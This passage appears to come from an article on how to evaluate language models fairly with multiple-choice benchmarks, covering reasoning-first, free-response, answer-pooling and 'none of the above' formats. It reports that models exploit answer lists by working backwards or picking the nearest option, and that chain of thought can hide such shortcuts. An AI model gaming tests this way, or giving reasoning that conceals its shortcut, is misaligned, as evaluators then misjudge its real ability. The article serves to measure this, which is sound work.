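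Checks of this kind cannot find reasoning that the model never wrote down. *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary of research at the German machine-learning centre MCML, warns that a convincing chain of thought can hide a shortcut.

### Asking for the answer before showing the options

Evaluators can prevent some of these problems by making the model work out its answer before it sees the options, so that the list can't influence the computed value. The model then can't recalculate until it reaches a listed number, or replace the question with a famous problem whose answer is listed. It could still repeat an answer it memorised in training.

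Raman and colleagues measured how much the order matters by testing 27 models on 15 benchmarks, using five kinds of format. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, and the benchmarks included MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and MATH.

| Format | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Options only | The options without the question |
| Ordinary multiple choice | The question and the options, before it reasons |
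| Free response | The question without options |
| Reasoning first | The question, then the options after it has reasoned |
| "None of the above" | A list in which that statement replaces one option |

The large gap between ordinary multiple choice and free response, mentioned earlier, includes points from lucky guesses. To remove them, Raman and colleagues compared the multiple-choice score with what a model would get if it solved the questions it could solve in free response and guessed the rest. For accuracy *M* with the options, accuracy *F* without them and *k* options per question, the excess is

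*E* = *M* − [*F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*].

o3 answered 77.3 per cent of the questions correctly in free response. Guessing among four options would add about 5.7 points, for a total of 83.0 per cent. If it scored 93 per cent with the options visible, the excess would be 10 points. That excess includes every way of using the list, such as eliminating options, working backwards from them and picking the nearest one.

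Nearly every model did better than guessing could explain, and reasoning models generally gained more than others. Nearest-option selection accounted for about a fifth to a third of the cases that the listed reasoning models got right only with the options, but for 82 per cent of such cases in Gemma 3 4B and 86 per cent in Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator who assumed one rate for all models would be badly wrong about some of them.

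Making the options harder didn't reliably stop models from exploiting them. Raman and colleagues showed models only the options from MMLU and from MMLU-Pro, which has more options and tougher wrong answers. MMLU-Pro was usually harder to exploit, but reasoning models still did better on it than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

When models reasoned first and then chose a letter without further reasoning, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how well they would do without options.

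This restriction is difficult to apply to reasoning models because many of them start reasoning again when the options appear. They can then revise the value to fit the list. Raman and colleagues avoided this by using Qwen3, whose reasoning they could switch off for the second step. With other models, an evaluator can save the first answer and use a program to match it to the options. The program returns a letter if one option is within the tolerance and "no match" otherwise.

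A separate selection step can also introduce errors. Some models gave the right answer in free response and then chose the wrong letter when the options appeared. The reported rate was below 1 per cent for Llama 3 8B but 67.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. Raman and colleagues recommend reporting reasoning and selection separately, because a combined score would make it look as if Qwen2.5-32B couldn't do problems it had already solved.

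### What a wrong option reveals about the mistake

Test writers often design wrong options to match particular mistakes. On the series question, 1.000 is the answer a student would get by leaving out the terms 1/eⁿ. If a model selects 1.000, the evaluator may conclude that the model forgot those terms.

But a model that calculated 1.1 through an unrelated slip would also choose 1.000, because it's the closest option. Raman and colleagues report in the 2026 summary of their study that a model's wrong choice often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. Counting which wrong options models choose is therefore a weak way to diagnose their errors. The saved value from free response is much more informative, since 1.1 and 1.000 indicate different mistakes.

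Findings by Balepur and colleagues suggest that not every use of the options is cheating. When a model saw only the options, the length of its reasoning barely affected its success. The reasoning passed their tests of faithfulness and showed that the model sometimes inferred the missing question. They argue that reading this reasoning could help to distinguish faulty questions from sensible test-taking.

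Their point matters most when the aim is to predict how a model will do on an exam, where using the list of options is part of the task. To find mismatches, the evaluator still needs a value that the list hasn't influenced, even if the model used the list sensibly.

Hiding the options requires a second request for each question and excludes questions such as "Which of the following is true?" Raman and colleagues kept only 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro after removing those that needed their options or seemed incomplete without them. Their whole study cost $2,147 in OpenAI fees and used nearly five years of computing time on a single graphics processor, though checking one benchmark would require far less.

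### Free responses need a reliable grader

Free response is the simplest alternative, and it gives no credit for a wrong value that merely lies closest to the right option.

Models can score much lower when questions come without answer options. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, asked eight models to do tasks such as identifying a plant disease from the same photographs, with and without answer options. Accuracy was 12.0 to 27.7 points lower without options. They argue that the lower figure is closer to what users would experience, because people naturally ask open questions.

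Open answers are harder to grade reliably. When Ranario and colleagues graded them by approximate text matching, scores were 4.7 to 17.4 points higher than when a language model judged them. But language models are not always better graders. Jo and colleagues asked people to check 100 graded answers to trivia questions. Qwen3-32B had accepted only 8 of the 51 answers that people considered correct, while another model tended to accept wrong ones.

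Free-response answers are easier to grade when they are numbers, because a program can apply a fixed tolerance. But free-response questions can't show how a model handles a defective list of options, because they don't include one. They can test whether GPT-5-mini finds 1.58198, but not whether it would then select 1.618.

### Pooling the options of several questions

Answer pooling, the method in which Eltahir and colleagues merged the options of several questions, keeps the exact grading of multiple choice but makes guessing much harder. The model may use each option only once. With five questions of four options each, the chance of guessing all five correctly falls from

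(1/4)⁵ ≈ 1 in 1,000

to

15!/20! ≈ 1 in 1.9 million.

Pooling could also reduce the credit for miscalculated answers. Suppose another question's options added 1.55 to the list for the series. The model's calculated value of 1.562 would then be closer to 1.55 than to 1.581, and the model would lose the point. But a longer list also makes a wrong value more likely to match an option by chance, and the evaluator may need a smaller tolerance to keep neighbouring options apart. Eltahir and colleagues didn't test this separately on calculations.

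If the evaluator deletes some answers from the pool, they know which questions should get "none" and don't need a judge. With two of five answers missing on long reading passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash handled all five questions correctly in only 30 per cent of groups, and seven of the eleven models did so in less than 1 per cent.

The method works best when a benchmark has several questions about the same text or subject. It makes prompts longer, and an option from one question may accidentally answer another. Three language models checked 1,500 reading questions for the second problem and flagged 113 (7.5 per cent). These were spread over 83 of the 300 groups, so excluding every affected group would remove more than a quarter of the test.

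### How the share of unanswerable questions changes the ranking

Evaluators can test most directly whether a model will reject every listed option by including questions with no valid option. But the proportion of such questions can change which model ranks first.

Let *a* be a model's accuracy when the correct option is present, *r* the rate at which it correctly rejects lists without one, and *m* the share of questions that lack a correct option. The overall accuracy is

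(1 − *m*)*a* + *mr*.

The table uses two invented models. The first is right on 70 per cent of ordinary questions and rejects 20 per cent of the bad lists. The second is right on 60 per cent and rejects 50 per cent.

| Share with no valid option | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 65 | 59 |
| 30 per cent | 55 | 57 |
| 50 per cent | 45 | 55 |

The second model overtakes the first once a quarter of the questions have no valid option, although neither model has changed a single answer.

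Ranario and colleagues found this effect in real models. They removed the correct class from 30 per cent of their multiple-choice questions, which made "None of the above" the right answer to those questions. Changing the share to 10 or 50 per cent shifted a model's accuracy by up to 7.7 points and reordered the top models. Each change alters *m* by 0.2, so a shift of 7.7 points means the model's two rates differed by about 38 points.

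No single value of *m* is correct for every purpose, so evaluators should report *a* and *r* separately. A reader can then calculate the score for whatever share of defective questions seems realistic. A combined score alone makes it hard to distinguish a model that often rejects good lists from one that rarely rejects bad ones.

Models also rejected the list more often when Ranario and colleagues took the wrong options from other datasets, which made many of them implausible. This happened whether or not the list contained the right answer. As in Kim and Jung's test, someone also has to check the labels first, which is probably the biggest drawback of this format.

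### Combining the formats

For calculations, an evaluator could ask for a free response first and then show a list of options that sometimes lacks the answer. The model would solve the series question without options, and a program would save its answer, 1.58198. In the same conversation, the model would then see either the original list or the list without 1.581, and would be told that it could reject all the options. The evaluator would record the selection and check whether the model had told the reader about any mismatch.

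Asking for the model's answer before showing it the options would reveal how many invalid choices followed a calculated answer that matched no option, a count missing from Kim and Jung's results. This would need at least two requests per question, and seeing its own answer might make the model more likely to reject every option than in an ordinary test. A comparison with the usual format, where the options are visible from the start, would show how large that effect is.

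Evaluators should also run each question more than once, because one transcript can prove that a model made an invalid choice but can't show how often it would do so again. In Ranario and colleagues' tests, shuffling the options hardly changed a model's overall accuracy, but models gave the same answer in all five orders on only 27 to 64 per cent of the questions.
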